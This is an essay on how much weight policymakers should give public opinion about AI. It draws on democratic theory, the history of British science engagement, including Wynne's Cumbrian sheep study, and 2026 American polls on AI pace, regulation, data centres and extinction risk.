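# Public opinion on AI risk and its limits as a guide to technology policy

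## Two claims about the public and new technology

Public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) is the range of answers that a population gives, or would give, to questions about AI, and how common each answer is. The questions range from ordinary matters, such as whether a school should use a chatbot or whether a company may build a data centre at the edge of a town, to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Governments must decide how much weight to give the answers. Writers on technology disagree about this, as they did before AI. Some hold that the public will not, or cannot, think through the issues raised by a powerful new technology. Others hold that people can think them through, and that they resist change when somebody else imposes it on them.

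People often answer a pollster's question even when they have no view on it, and researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. A considered judgement is the view a person holds after balanced information, discussion and time to think. Much of what polls record is somewhere between the two. Salience, which is separate from both, is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. A voter may have a considered judgement on AI and still choose a candidate because of the candidate's views on rents.

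David Wood, a British futurist, makes room for both sides of the dispute in one short chapter of *The Singularity Principles* (2022). The book proposes rules for the development of AI and other powerful technologies. The Singularity is the moment when machines overtake human intelligence in general. In the chapter, which appears online as Transpolitica's *Key success factors*, Wood asks for an "ongoing programme of public discussion and mutual education". He wants the programme to clear away misunderstandings for people who do not know about the subject, and to help those who do not want to know overcome "the psychological traits that lead to Singularity denialism". He also wants to keep fear and wonder alive in the public mind, to raise the subject's salience and keep it urgent.

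Further down the page, Wood warns that rules "perceived as being imposed from outside" always arouse distrust. He writes that people will suspect they are giving up freedoms or useful products for the benefit of "elites" or "outsiders". He proposes inviting people from all walks of life to improve the rules. Wood offers no evidence that the public needs teaching or that it distrusts imposed rules, but the two claims could both be true.

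Wood fears that people will resent a restriction on technology, but most complaints about imposition concern the technology itself. In *Down with AI doom*, Devlin (2026) reports resistance in Britain to the rapid spread of chatbots and similar systems, and says that people are growing frustrated "at having no say in how it is shaped". The finding comes from the institute at King's College London led by Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society there. People on any side of the argument over AI can therefore make this complaint. An employer who puts a chatbot on every desk imposes something, and so would a government that halted AI research by decree. Wood's own principles would need "pervasive surveillance" to catch people who break them, which some citizens who would welcome limits on AI may not want.

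### The claims as arguments

The doubt about the public contains two claims that need different evidence. The unwillingness claim is about motivation:

1. A sound judgement on a powerful new technology takes sustained attention to how it works and what it might do.
2. Most people choose not to give it that attention, even when good information is easy to get.
3. So most people's opinions on the technology are not sound judgements, and a policymaker should give them little weight.

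The inability claim is about competence:

1. A sound judgement on a powerful new technology takes a grasp of technical facts, probabilities and uncertainties.
2. Most people could not reach that grasp even if they tried, with good materials and enough time.
3. So most people's opinions on the technology are not sound judgements, and a policymaker should give them little weight.

Against both stands the imposition claim:

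1. Given information and a part in the decision, ordinary people can form reasonable views on a technology that affects them.
2. Companies, experts and governments often introduce or restrict technologies without giving those people a part in the decision.
3. People resist mainly because of that exclusion, and many would accept the same change if they had a say in it.
4. So a policymaker should answer resistance by sharing the decision, and explaining the technology again will do little.

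The premises above are not enough to support the conclusion about "little weight". Someone who cannot follow how a language model works may still know whether she wants one to mark her child's homework. The imposition argument depends most on its third premise, because that premise is a claim about causes. Showing that people deserve a say does not show that they resist because they have none. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, argues that people who depend on schools, employers and public agencies "deserve a voice" in where AI belongs. This claim about fairness could be right even if having a say changed nobody's mind about AI.

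Critics who attribute the inability claim to others are easier to find than authors who state it outright themselves. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison came close in a 2023 article about AI for The Conversation, writing that "most democratic societies struggle to hold nuanced debates about new technologies". But their claim is about collective debate, and a country could lack a forum for that even if every citizen were able to think the question through. The researchers also want wider public participation, and in their 2020 survey 64.6% of American adults felt that the public should have a say in how society applies scientific research and technology.

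In Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI*, Wood, too, criticises most discussion of advanced AI, citing one-dimensional analysis, naive solutions and unhelpful doom. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that at least matches people across all kinds of reasoning.) He criticises academics and think tanks as well as social media, so his complaint gives no reason to prefer the opinions of academics or think tanks to the public's.

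### From the deficit model to engagement

British science policy went through this dispute a generation before chatbots. In 1983 the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, asked a group under the geneticist Walter Bodmer to find out how well the public understood science. The group's report, *The Public Understanding of Science* (1985), is usually known as the Bodmer report. Critics came to treat it as the classic statement of the deficit model, the assumption that people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge of it, so that information will win them over. The deficit model conflicts with the inability claim because it assumes the public can learn, though people often conflate the two.

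Bodmer's group found gaps in knowledge. In a Gallup survey for *New Scientist*, 36% of British adults could not name a major postwar scientific achievement. The group also estimated that three to four million adults had too little literacy or numeracy to learn much science. That is closer to evidence of inability, but these adults, though a serious number, were a minority of the country. The group warned that "hostility, or even indifference" to science weakened British industry, yet its own evidence suggested that the public was willing to learn. An average of 9.2 million people watched each edition of the television programme *Tomorrow's World* in 1982–83, and people in European surveys said that they wanted to know more. The group itself remarked that people who worked in science complained most loudly that public understanding was inadequate.

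The group wrote that wider understanding "will not automatically lead to a consensus", though it expected better decisions. It relied most heavily on ignorance to explain why people demand absolute safety from nuclear power stations but tolerate far worse odds in private transport. It mentioned beliefs about "the power of large organizations and the freedom of the individual" as possible reasons, then attributed much of the contradiction to a mistaken idea of what science can deliver. The imposition claim starts from the reason the group passed over quickly, since a driver chooses to drive, while someone living near a power station bears a risk he never chose.

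A year later, the Chernobyl accident gave the sociologist Brian Wynne his case. In May 1986 rain washed radioactive caesium from the reactor onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. Scientists and political leaders dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government abruptly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. It gave assurances that the ban would last about three weeks, but then extended it indefinitely. Wynne explains in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) that the scientists had relied on observations of alkaline clay soils, which trap caesium. Caesium stays mobile in the acid peat of the uplands, so it passed back into the grass and then into the lambs. About 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restriction when he wrote.

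Wynne interviewed hill farmers and found that they judged the science by the conduct of the people who brought it. Scientists fenced sheep into plots on the open fell to test whether the mineral bentonite would bind the caesium. The farmers told them the experiment would fail because hill sheep lose condition behind fences. The scientists went ahead, then quietly gave up for that reason. Officials advised keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, which one farmer said would be "reduced to a desert in days". The farmers were angriest about being restricted by people who knew so little about hill farming. When people disregard science, Wynne argued, it is often because they do not "identify with it, morally speaking", and teaching them more of it will not help.

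The study is good evidence that laypeople can know things that experts need. It is weaker evidence about the public at large, because these farmers were specialists in their own trade with their income at stake, and few people are in that position with AI. The farmers were also partly wrong about the source of the contamination. Many blamed Sellafield, the nuclear plant next door, while scientists insisted it was Chernobyl, citing the ratio of two caesium isotopes. Later findings showed that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl, and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and a 1957 fire at the Sellafield site. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a Times Higher Education review of a book of such cases, with Wynne's as the model, drew a much simpler lesson, that the locals "had great difficulty with understanding science" and distrusted experts. Interviews after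 the event cannot establish how much of the science the farmers failed to understand and how much they understood but did not believe.

Official opinion moved towards Wynne's view. After mad cow disease and the dispute over genetically modified food, a House of Lords committee published *Science and Society* in 2000. Lord Jenkin, who chaired the inquiry, told the Lords in February 2001 that the committee had found a public interested in popular science but with little trust in what scientists told it. When people reject an expert's assertion, the committee wrote, they may be objecting to a debate that "distorts or excludes other legitimate concerns" by treating the whole issue as a scientific one. It called for "a new mood of dialogue" in place of one-way instruction. Such dialogue is usually called public engagement, which covers any organised process in which non-specialists discuss a technology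 with those who develop or govern it. Wynne was one of the committee's two specialist advisers, so its report is a sign of his influence rather than independent support for his findings.

Lord Winston, a scientist, still held the older view in the same debate. He told the House that people's objections are often greater at first than "once the issues are clearly explained". His evidence was that members had heard loud protests before a vote on stem cell research and received no letters about it afterwards, though the lack of letters may equally mean that opponents gave up after losing the vote.

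Down To Earth's 2000 article *Demystifying science* objected that openness and dialogue were not enough without "empowering" the public. A ministry can hold many public meetings and still make the decision it had already planned. When the Royal Society returned to Bodmer's themes in 2026, it called the Lords report "a pivotal moment" and took for granted that two-way engagement was the model.

The same argument has returned over AI. After the American midterm elections of November 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry Thinks It Has a PR Problem* mocked AI companies for blaming their unpopularity on "the messaging", which is a commercial version of the deficit model. It replied that voters "understand the trade-offs". It also admits that some of their objections are not well-founded, such as the alarm over water use, so people may be wrong about a fact and still understand what they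 are rejecting.

### Facts, forecasts, values and consent

"What does the public think?" is too coarse a question for a policymaker, who might be asking about facts, forecasts, values or consent. The Cumbrian case involves all four. Whether caesium stays mobile in peat and whether a fenced hill sheep loses weight are questions of fact. How long the contamination would last was a forecast. How much hardship for farmers is justified by a given reduction of caesium in the nation's lamb is a question of values. Whether the farmers agreed to bear that hardship, or to live beside a nuclear plant in the first place, is a question of consent.

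Questions about AI divide in roughly the same way. What a current system can do is a question of fact, and whether a later one will escape human control is a forecast. How much risk of disaster is worth taking for faster medical progress is a question of values. Whether a company may take that risk on everyone else's behalf is a question of consent.

Asking the public is a poor way to establish technical facts, except facts about people's own work and lives, where it may be the only way. There is no strong reason to expect the public to forecast well, but its forecasts should be judged against the record of experts, who produced the three-week estimate. Specialists have no special authority on values. Nobody can consent on another person's behalf, so a poll can suggest that people would consent but can't replace their consent. Even if 60% of a sample agree, they have no power to agree for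 the other 40%. An election or a law may bind a minority, but only under rules that the minority also lives by.

Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists who re-examined Wynne's case, want to "disentangle expertise from political rights" in technical decisions. If these are separate, a citizen's right to a say does not depend on knowing the science, nor does it make her an expert. Much of the dispute about the public is then over separate questions. The unwillingness and inability claims are mainly about facts and forecasts, while the imposition claim is mainly about consent, so someone could accept all three.

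The two claims conflict over values, because what people want depends partly on what they believe. Bodmer's group observed that many people want new drugs but oppose the animal experiments behind them. A policymaker cannot tell from a survey answer whether such a person has weighed the matter and decided that the drugs are not worth the experiments, or has never heard that the drugs depend on them.

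### What would count as evidence

People may get a pollster's factual question wrong because they are unwilling to learn the answer, unable to learn it, or have never had occasion to. A wrong answer fits all three explanations equally well, so it is very weak evidence here.

To test whether people are unwilling to engage with a decision, one has to make engaging easy and see whether they do. The claim that they are unwilling is stronger if they turn down clear information and an invitation to take part even when the decision affects their own street, and weaker if they come, read and stay to the end. Survey answers such as the 64.6% who want a public say are weak evidence against the claim, since telling an interviewer that one would like to be consulted takes no effort. Low turnout is also ambiguous, because people may stay away from a meeting they expect to change nothing.

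The claim of inability needs a harder test, in which people have had every chance to learn. Researchers could use a mini-public, a small group of citizens, usually picked by lot to mirror the population, who study and discuss an issue. The claim would gain support if, at the end, members still confused the basic facts, contradicted themselves, or showed large framing effects (answers that shift with a question's wording, order or context when its substance stays the same), provided that experts did better on the same test. Steady answers, and reasons that respond to evidence, would count against it. The deficit model also predicts that support for a technology rises with knowledge, which researchers can check separately.

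For the imposition claim, the comparison must hold the technology and its effects constant and vary only who decides. The claim is supported if people accept a technology when they vote for it themselves but reject it when it is imposed. It is weakened if they reject the technology just as firmly when the choice is theirs, or if they come to like an imposed change once the benefits appear. People who dislike a result often complain about the procedure, so it matters whether those who got what they wanted also mind having had no say. Defenders of the claim can also dismiss opposition that persists after a consultation by calling the consultation a sham, so no result can count against the claim unless researchers decide beforehand what counts as a real say.

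## Arguments about what ordinary citizens are able to judge

### Time to learn, and reasons to learn

American civics textbooks of the 1920s taught that a citizen with a job, a family and a few free hours should keep up with everything from city sewers to Indian opium. Walter Lippmann (1925), in *The Phantom Public*, called this an unattainable ideal. He admitted that he couldn't keep up either, although he was a journalist who spent most of his time on public affairs, and that he had never met a president or a professor who could. Many people had stopped trying. In the Chicago mayoral election of 1923, only 723,000 of 1.4 million eligible people voted, and about a quarter of the non-voters researchers interviewed said they had no interest at all.

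Lippmann's complaint differs a little from both the unwillingness claim and the inability claim, because he thought people would give public affairs too little time "even if they had genius". He included specialists, since an expert on banking is an amateur on sewers. He concluded that the public always judges decisions from outside. It can "reward or punish a result" and support one side against another, but it cannot write the policy. On this view, a minister can learn from a poll that people dislike what a chatbot company has done, but not how to draft the company's licence.

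In 1927 the philosopher John Dewey accepted much of Lippmann's description but argued that people do not need the skill to carry out an inquiry, only the ability to judge how its findings bear on their common concerns. He added that nobody could know how well they would judge while secrecy and propaganda kept the facts from them. Dewey also expected experts who governed alone to lose touch with the needs they were meant to serve. He compared the public to the wearer of a shoe, who knows where it pinches even if the shoemaker knows better how to mend it. This is a good argument for consulting people about a technology already in use, but a weaker one for a technology that doesn't exist yet, because nobody has experienced its effects.

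Lippmann's citizen has no time to learn. The economist Anthony Downs argued that even a citizen with time to spare has little reason to. Downs, in *Economic Theory of Political Action*, started from the rule that people gather information as long as they expect to gain more from it than it costs them. For a self-interested voter, studying before an election pays only if

p × B > C

where p is the chance that his one vote decides the result, B is what he gains if the better party wins, and C is the cost of finding out which party is better. Suppose the better party is worth $1,000 to him and his chance of deciding the election is one in ten million. Studying is then worth a hundredth of a cent, which will not pay for the time it takes to read one article. Everyone would gain from a well-informed electorate, but each voter gets that gain whether or not he studied, so each leaves the studying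 to others. Downs allowed exceptions for people who enjoy politics, expect a very close result, want to sway other voters or lobby the government. For the rest, he wrote, ignorance is "a highly rational response to the facts of political life". An answer to a pollster probably affects policy even less than a vote does, so there is less reason still to prepare for one.

In *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Christiano replies to a cruder version of this argument, which he thinks later sceptics wrongly took from Downs. It assumes that voters care mostly about themselves. If the better party is worth $1,000 to each of 50 million people, a one-in-ten-million chance of electing it is worth $5,000 to a voter who cares about all of them equally. Few people are that generous, but surveys suggest that voters do care about the common good. Many also do their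 share in joint efforts such as recycling without asking whether their own part makes a difference. The crude version also implies that educated people should know no more about politics than anyone else, since they are best able to work out that studying it is pointless, yet they do know more. Downs has an answer to this last objection, which is that people with professional jobs pick up a lot of political information at work without extra effort.

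Christiano's better argument is that people can act sensibly on subjects they know little about by relying on others who know more. Between 30% and 60% of people get basic questions about politics wrong, but they do about as badly on what is in their food and how their machines work, and they still manage to eat and drive. The harm done by ignorance therefore depends on the quality of the advice they get. Downs gave a reason to worry about that advice. Informing and persuading voters costs money, so those who have money, often including companies with a new technology to sell, get more influence than their own votes would give them.

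### Unstable answers and steady totals

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published a test of whether survey answers reflect real views. He used interviews in which researchers had asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered at random. People's first answers also predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the second answers should have predicted the third better. On one question, about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power, the answers almost perfectly fitted a model in which some people held a fixed view and everyone else answered at random.

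If 65% of people repeat their answer when asked again, Converse's model implies that only about 30% have a view. The other 70% answer at random, and half of them repeat their answer by chance. Converse claimed this split for only one question, and the others fitted the model less well. Critics have also attributed some of the instability to vague questions, a claim that survey tests of non-attitudes can examine.

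Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, in *The Rational Public* (1992), argued that the public as a whole can be steady even when individuals are not. In decades of American polls, they found that opinion on most policy questions changed little, and that when it did change, it usually followed events in an understandable way. Converse's proportions show how this could happen. Suppose that of 1,000 people, 200 firmly support a policy, 100 firmly oppose it and 700 answer by tossing a coin. Two successive polls would each show about 550 in favour, though many individuals would have switched sides between them. If 100 firm supporters turned against the policy, the figure would drop to about 450. The polls would therefore track changes in real opinion, even though they would make a two-to-one majority among people with firm views look narrow.

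This works only if the random answers are equally likely to be yes or no. If the wording of the question leads 60% of the people who would otherwise answer at random to say yes, the same poll will show 620 in favour each time it is repeated. Consistent results may therefore still be wrong about what people think.

### When a majority is likely to be right

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 how likely a majority is to be right. His jury theorem assumes that there are two options, that one of them is correct, and that each voter has the same chance of picking it, independently of the others. If three voters are each right 51% of the time, the chance that all three or exactly two of them are right is 0.51³ + 3 × 0.51² × 0.49, or about 51.5%. The majority's advantage over a single voter grows with the number of voters.

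| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 51% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 49% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 3 | 51.5% | 48.5% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |

Lippmann denied that the "compounding of individual ignorances" could direct public affairs. He is correct if voters know nothing and are each right half the time, because the majority in a crowd of any size is then also right half the time. But a majority of 1,001 voters is a fairly good judge if each voter is right 51% of the time, and a worse judge than any single voter if each is right 49% of the time.

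The theorem also fails if voters tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of the 1,001 voters has a one-in-ten chance of copying a single headline and otherwise judges alone. If the headline is also right 51% of the time, each voter is still right 51% of the time, but about 100 of them now copy the same headline. Each voter's chance of being right is 55.9% when the headline is right and 45.9% when it is wrong, so the majority is almost certain to agree with the headline. The majority is therefore right about 51% of the time, no better than one voter, and adding a million more voters would not help.

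The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that real voters do err in the same direction. He compared economists' answers to a 1996 survey about the American economy with those of the general public. The public was more suspicious of markets and foreign trade, worried more about technology displacing workers, and was gloomier in general. He found that economists' incomes and politics did not explain most of the gap. Building on Downs, Caplan reasoned that because one vote decides nothing, a voter can hold a comforting false belief without being worse off for it.

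This argument measures error against economists' views, so its strength depends on how far economists agree. Christiano makes this point in his chapter in *Deliberative Systems* (2012) against two other sceptics, Guido Pincione and Fernando Tesón, who cite public support for the minimum wage as proof that voters ignore economics. He replies that economists disagree a good deal about the minimum wage. Caplan's comparison is more convincing on questions where nearly all economists agree, such as the general benefits of trade. On a new technology, researchers may have no comparable consensus to measure the public against.

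### Rule by the informed

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues for giving more political power to people who know more, for example by testing voters or giving extra votes to those who qualify. He compares voters to jurors, arguing that citizens should not have to live under policies imposed by an ignorant majority, just as a defendant should not go to prison because the jurors ignored the evidence.

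Christiano responds that democracies have generally done better than regimes that claimed to give power to the knowledgeable, and that groups have tended to get better treatment once they could vote. He cites the economic historian Gavin Wright on the American South, where literacy tests and poll taxes kept Black citizens and many poor whites from voting. Both groups lost funding for schools and other public services, and much of it returned fairly soon after the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Southern officials used the tests to exclude people by race, so this history is not a fair trial of Brennan's proposal, but it does show how the people who write a voting test could abuse it.

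Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, thinks that real deliberation works only in groups of up to a few dozen or a few hundred people. She argues that differences in how the members think can matter more than their individual ability. Five engineers with the same training tend to get stuck at the same point, and a sixth person who is worse at engineering may see a way past it. The Cumbrian farmers who predicted that fencing hill sheep would ruin the experiment are an example. For this to work, the members must know something relevant, talk to one another and recognise a better answer when they hear one. Her argument therefore supports small, mixed groups, but it gives little support to polls, because the respondents never meet.

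### Citizens choose ends, experts choose means

In his 2012 chapter, Christiano argues that citizens should choose the aims of their society and the trade-offs between them, such as how much growth to give up for cleaner air. Parties should offer packages of aims, legislators should bargain over them, and officials and experts should work out how to achieve those aims. His main reason is that people come to understand values and their own interests through everyday life, without special study. In his later article, he adds that a society as varied as ours could not agree on who the experts on its aims would be.

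Experts may pursue their own aims without citizens noticing. For this reason, Christiano came to think that citizens need to do more than choose the aims, and that they also need reasonable confidence that the government is pursuing them. But that confidence depends on facts that some citizens know much better than others, so Downs's problem arises again. It is milder here because it is usually easier to see whether the air is cleaner than to design a law that will clean it.

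*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an assembly could develop sound norms about AI safety and responsibility but is poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident. Diagnosis needs speed and specialised knowledge, and the details may be dangerous to share.

### Technologies nobody has lived with

People can more easily judge whether a policy is working when they have some experience of what it governs. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the difficulty of controlling a technology without that experience, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows its effects well enough to say what to change. By the time the effects are plain, industries and habits depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. In 1900 a city could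 easily have restricted cars but had little idea why it should. By 1960 its residents knew about the smog and the road deaths, but many of them had moved to suburbs where they could not manage without a car.

The Collingridge dilemma implies that public opinion about a technology is likely to be best informed when it is hardest to act on, because by then the technology is entrenched. Experts can't reliably predict a technology's effects early on either, so the dilemma is no reason to trust their long-range forecasts over other people's. Collingridge advised preferring choices that are easy to correct later.

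Citizens find it harder to judge a technology that changes quickly, because the shortcuts that help voters on other issues take time to develop. Parties have to take positions, and people have to learn whose advice is reliable. Lippmann complained that modern problems "appear and change faster than any set of teachers can grasp them". When a technology is also unfamiliar, most people may get their ideas of it from the same few films and news stories, in which case their errors will not cancel out. Experts who trained in the same few laboratories may also share errors.

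Lippmann thought the public could play a role by voting out a government that made a bad decision. This does little good if the harm is irreversible, and none if nobody survives to vote. So the harder a technology's harm would be to reverse, the more reason there is to ask people about it early, even though that is when they know least about it.

### The claim of those who bear the risk

According to the argument from consent, people who will bear the risks of a technology have a claim to be asked about it, however little they know. Similarly, a surgeon understands the odds of an operation far better than the patient does, but still needs the patient's permission because the patient is the one who may die.

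Ignorance is a problem for this argument. Downs concluded in his 1957 book, in a passage quoted by the blogger DBx (2017), that when voters do not inform themselves, "the election does not reflect the true consent of the governed". But ignorance undermines consent more than it undermines refusal. A patient who agrees to treatment without hearing the risks has not really given permission, but a patient who refuses it for a poor reason has still refused. If the same holds for technology, a company cannot treat uninformed support for its product as permission, and a government cannot override public opposition just because the public is uninformed.

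The comparison with surgery is limited, though, because a surgeon can operate on one patient and leave the next alone, while a power station or a powerful AI system puts a whole population at risk together. If every person had a veto, no government could build a road. Refusing a technology also harms people, such as patients who would have lived if medicine had advanced faster, and nobody can ask people who are not born yet what they would choose. People can reasonably claim a fair part in the decision, but not a veto, and the argument does not imply that they will decide well.

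### When experts disagree about the facts

The idea that citizens should choose the ends and experts the means is easiest to defend when the experts agree. Suppose citizens would accept up to a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster in return for much faster medical progress. One group of experts puts the chance at one in ten, and another puts it at one in a million. Under the citizens' standard, the technology should be banned if the first group is right and permitted if the second is, so whoever chooses which experts to rely on also decides the policy.

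Christiano defends voters who don't follow economics on the minimum wage by pointing out that economists disagree about it. But if that disagreement excuses voters, it also leaves officials without settled economics to apply on the voters' behalf, which makes his position harder to maintain.

Citizens can decide part of the question without knowing which group is right, because that part depends on values. They can judge whether it is worse to ban a safe technology or to permit a dangerous one, and which side should have to prove its case. The system in the example would stay banned for now if developers first had to satisfy the more worried group, but it would go ahead if opponents first had to prove the danger.

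Citizens cannot avoid judging some facts, because any rule for acting on experts' risk estimates has to say whose estimates count. Otherwise a single crank could block any technology, or a single paid consultant could approve it. Laypeople can check some things about an expert, such as who pays her, how she answers her critics and whether her earlier predictions came true. Her past predictions are usually the most useful check, but they help least with a kind of disaster that has never happened, because nobody has a record of predicting one.

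## What opinion polls on AI find

### American opinion in the autumn of 2026

Most Americans say AI is developing too fast and is bad for society. From 24 to 28 September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults whether AI in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. 64% said too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). From 9 to 13 October, Ipsos asked 2,545 adults, for ABC News and The Washington Post, whether AI was good or bad for society. 57% answered bad and 42% good (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Critics felt more strongly, with 17% calling AI extremely bad and only 2% extremely good.

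The same people were more positive about AI's effect on themselves. Half said it was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad. Answers about work show a similar gap. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 adults, taken from 19 to 23 March, in which 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities. Only 30% of people with jobs were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. These answers are consistent. If AI eliminated one job in ten, the people who predicted fewer jobs would be right, even though nine in ten workers would keep theirs.

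Most Americans want AI to slow down, but few want to stop it completely. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 adults YouGov questioned from 16 to 18 September wanted to stop AI completely, and that most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, completed on 20 September, found that 55% thought slowing AI down would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. When Ipsos asked which mattered more, 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. The United States can hardly slow down and still develop AI faster than China unless China slows down too, so some of the people questioned for CBS probably want two things that conflict.

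A temporary halt has more support than a permanent one. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late September poll that offered people four options for American AI companies. Stopping development of powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety was chosen by 30%, and slowing down by 47%. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. Of these, 48% supported pausing work on more advanced models and 31% supported continuing it, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

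Most people also want more regulation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,330 adult citizens surveyed in February and March said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Even among those who expected AI's effects on the country to be very positive, 43% agreed. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that majorities of likely voters in both parties favored mandatory safety standards, though respondents had to choose between rival approaches.

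Data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI systems, are less popular than AI itself. In the October Ipsos poll, 66% opposed building new ones anywhere in the country and 72% opposed one in their own community. The small gap suggests that most opponents object to more than having one nearby. In March, Quinnipiac asked people who opposed a local data centre about three possible reasons, and 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Data centres can raise electricity bills even for people who live far from them.

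Some of these polls are more reliable than others. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys that recruited people at random, and each found more negative views of AI than positive ones. He left out opt-in panels, whose members signed up to answer questions, because they can give badly wrong results. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when the Pew Research Center put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% did. YouGov, which ran the CBS poll, also uses an opt-in panel.

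Random sampling doesn't show how firmly people hold their views. In the October Ipsos poll, nearly everyone chose between good and bad, and 57% called AI bad for society. When Reuters and Ipsos asked about AI's impact on society in September, 39% said negative, 11% said positive, and the other half were unsure or didn't answer. Many of the 57% may therefore have leaned only slightly towards "bad", or had no view until Ipsos asked.

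### Extinction and nearer dangers

In the October Ipsos poll, extinction ranked last of five dangers. 73% of people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% for the loss of many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, 54% for greater economic inequality, and 33% for human extinction. But Ipsos asked how high each risk was, not how bad the result would be. Someone who thinks AI has a one-in-20 chance of killing everyone may not call that a high risk, but may still fear it more than losing a job.

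Other polls on extinction have found both much higher and slightly lower figures. Quinnipiac asked in September, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" and 73% were very or somewhat concerned. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks down a Politico poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll by the magazine The Argument in which 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely.

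| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Broadest answer | Strongest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | September | US adults | 73% very or somewhat concerned | 38% very concerned |
| Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | 63% see at least a moderate risk | 37% see a significant risk or near-certainty |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | – | 33% see a high risk |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | – | 27% call extinction likely |

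The polls' figures are fairly close when only the strongest answers are counted. These all fall between 27% and 38%, so perhaps a third of Americans think extinction from AI may well happen. The headline figures of 63% and 73% also include milder answers. A passenger can be somewhat concerned about a plane crash while thinking one very unlikely, so Quinnipiac's 73% is weaker evidence than Roser suggests that most Americans believe there is a risk to human survival.

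In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

### What has changed since 2025

Americans' views of AI worsened between 2025 and 2026. In April 2025, 44% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and by March 2026, 55% did. The share expecting more good than harm fell from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Much of the rise in pessimism may have come from people who previously had no opinion.

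Gallup and Bentley University have asked Americans since 2023 whether AI does more harm than good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% said more harm in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Opinion turned sharply against AI between 2025 and 2026, but only returned to about its 2023 level. Adults aged 18 to 29 are an exception, with 47% saying more harm in 2026, up from 30% in 2023.

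Anger about AI has grown too. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 19% of Americans were angry about AI in late 2024 and 30% were in the summer of 2026. The figures come from the Rutgers-led National AI Opinion Monitor. Its latest survey had 5,154 respondents, who were not a random sample, so the change over time is probably more trustworthy than either percentage.

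Fear about jobs has risen in every polling series. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of respondents expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. In Gallup and Bentley's polls, the share expecting job losses rose from 73% to 79% in a year. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their job obsolete rose seven points, to 27%. These pollsters asked different people different questions, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the rise.

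### A steady total and what it hides

Pew has asked one question every year since 2021, about whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2021 it referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition, but the answer options were the same. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives these figures for people who are more concerned than excited, counting independents with the party they lean towards:

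| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

Concern about AI jumped after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and has stayed within two points of 52% since, though AI has improved enormously. People may have formed a settled view when they saw what a chatbot could do, and had no good reason to change it since. Or they may give pollsters the same general answer whatever AI does.

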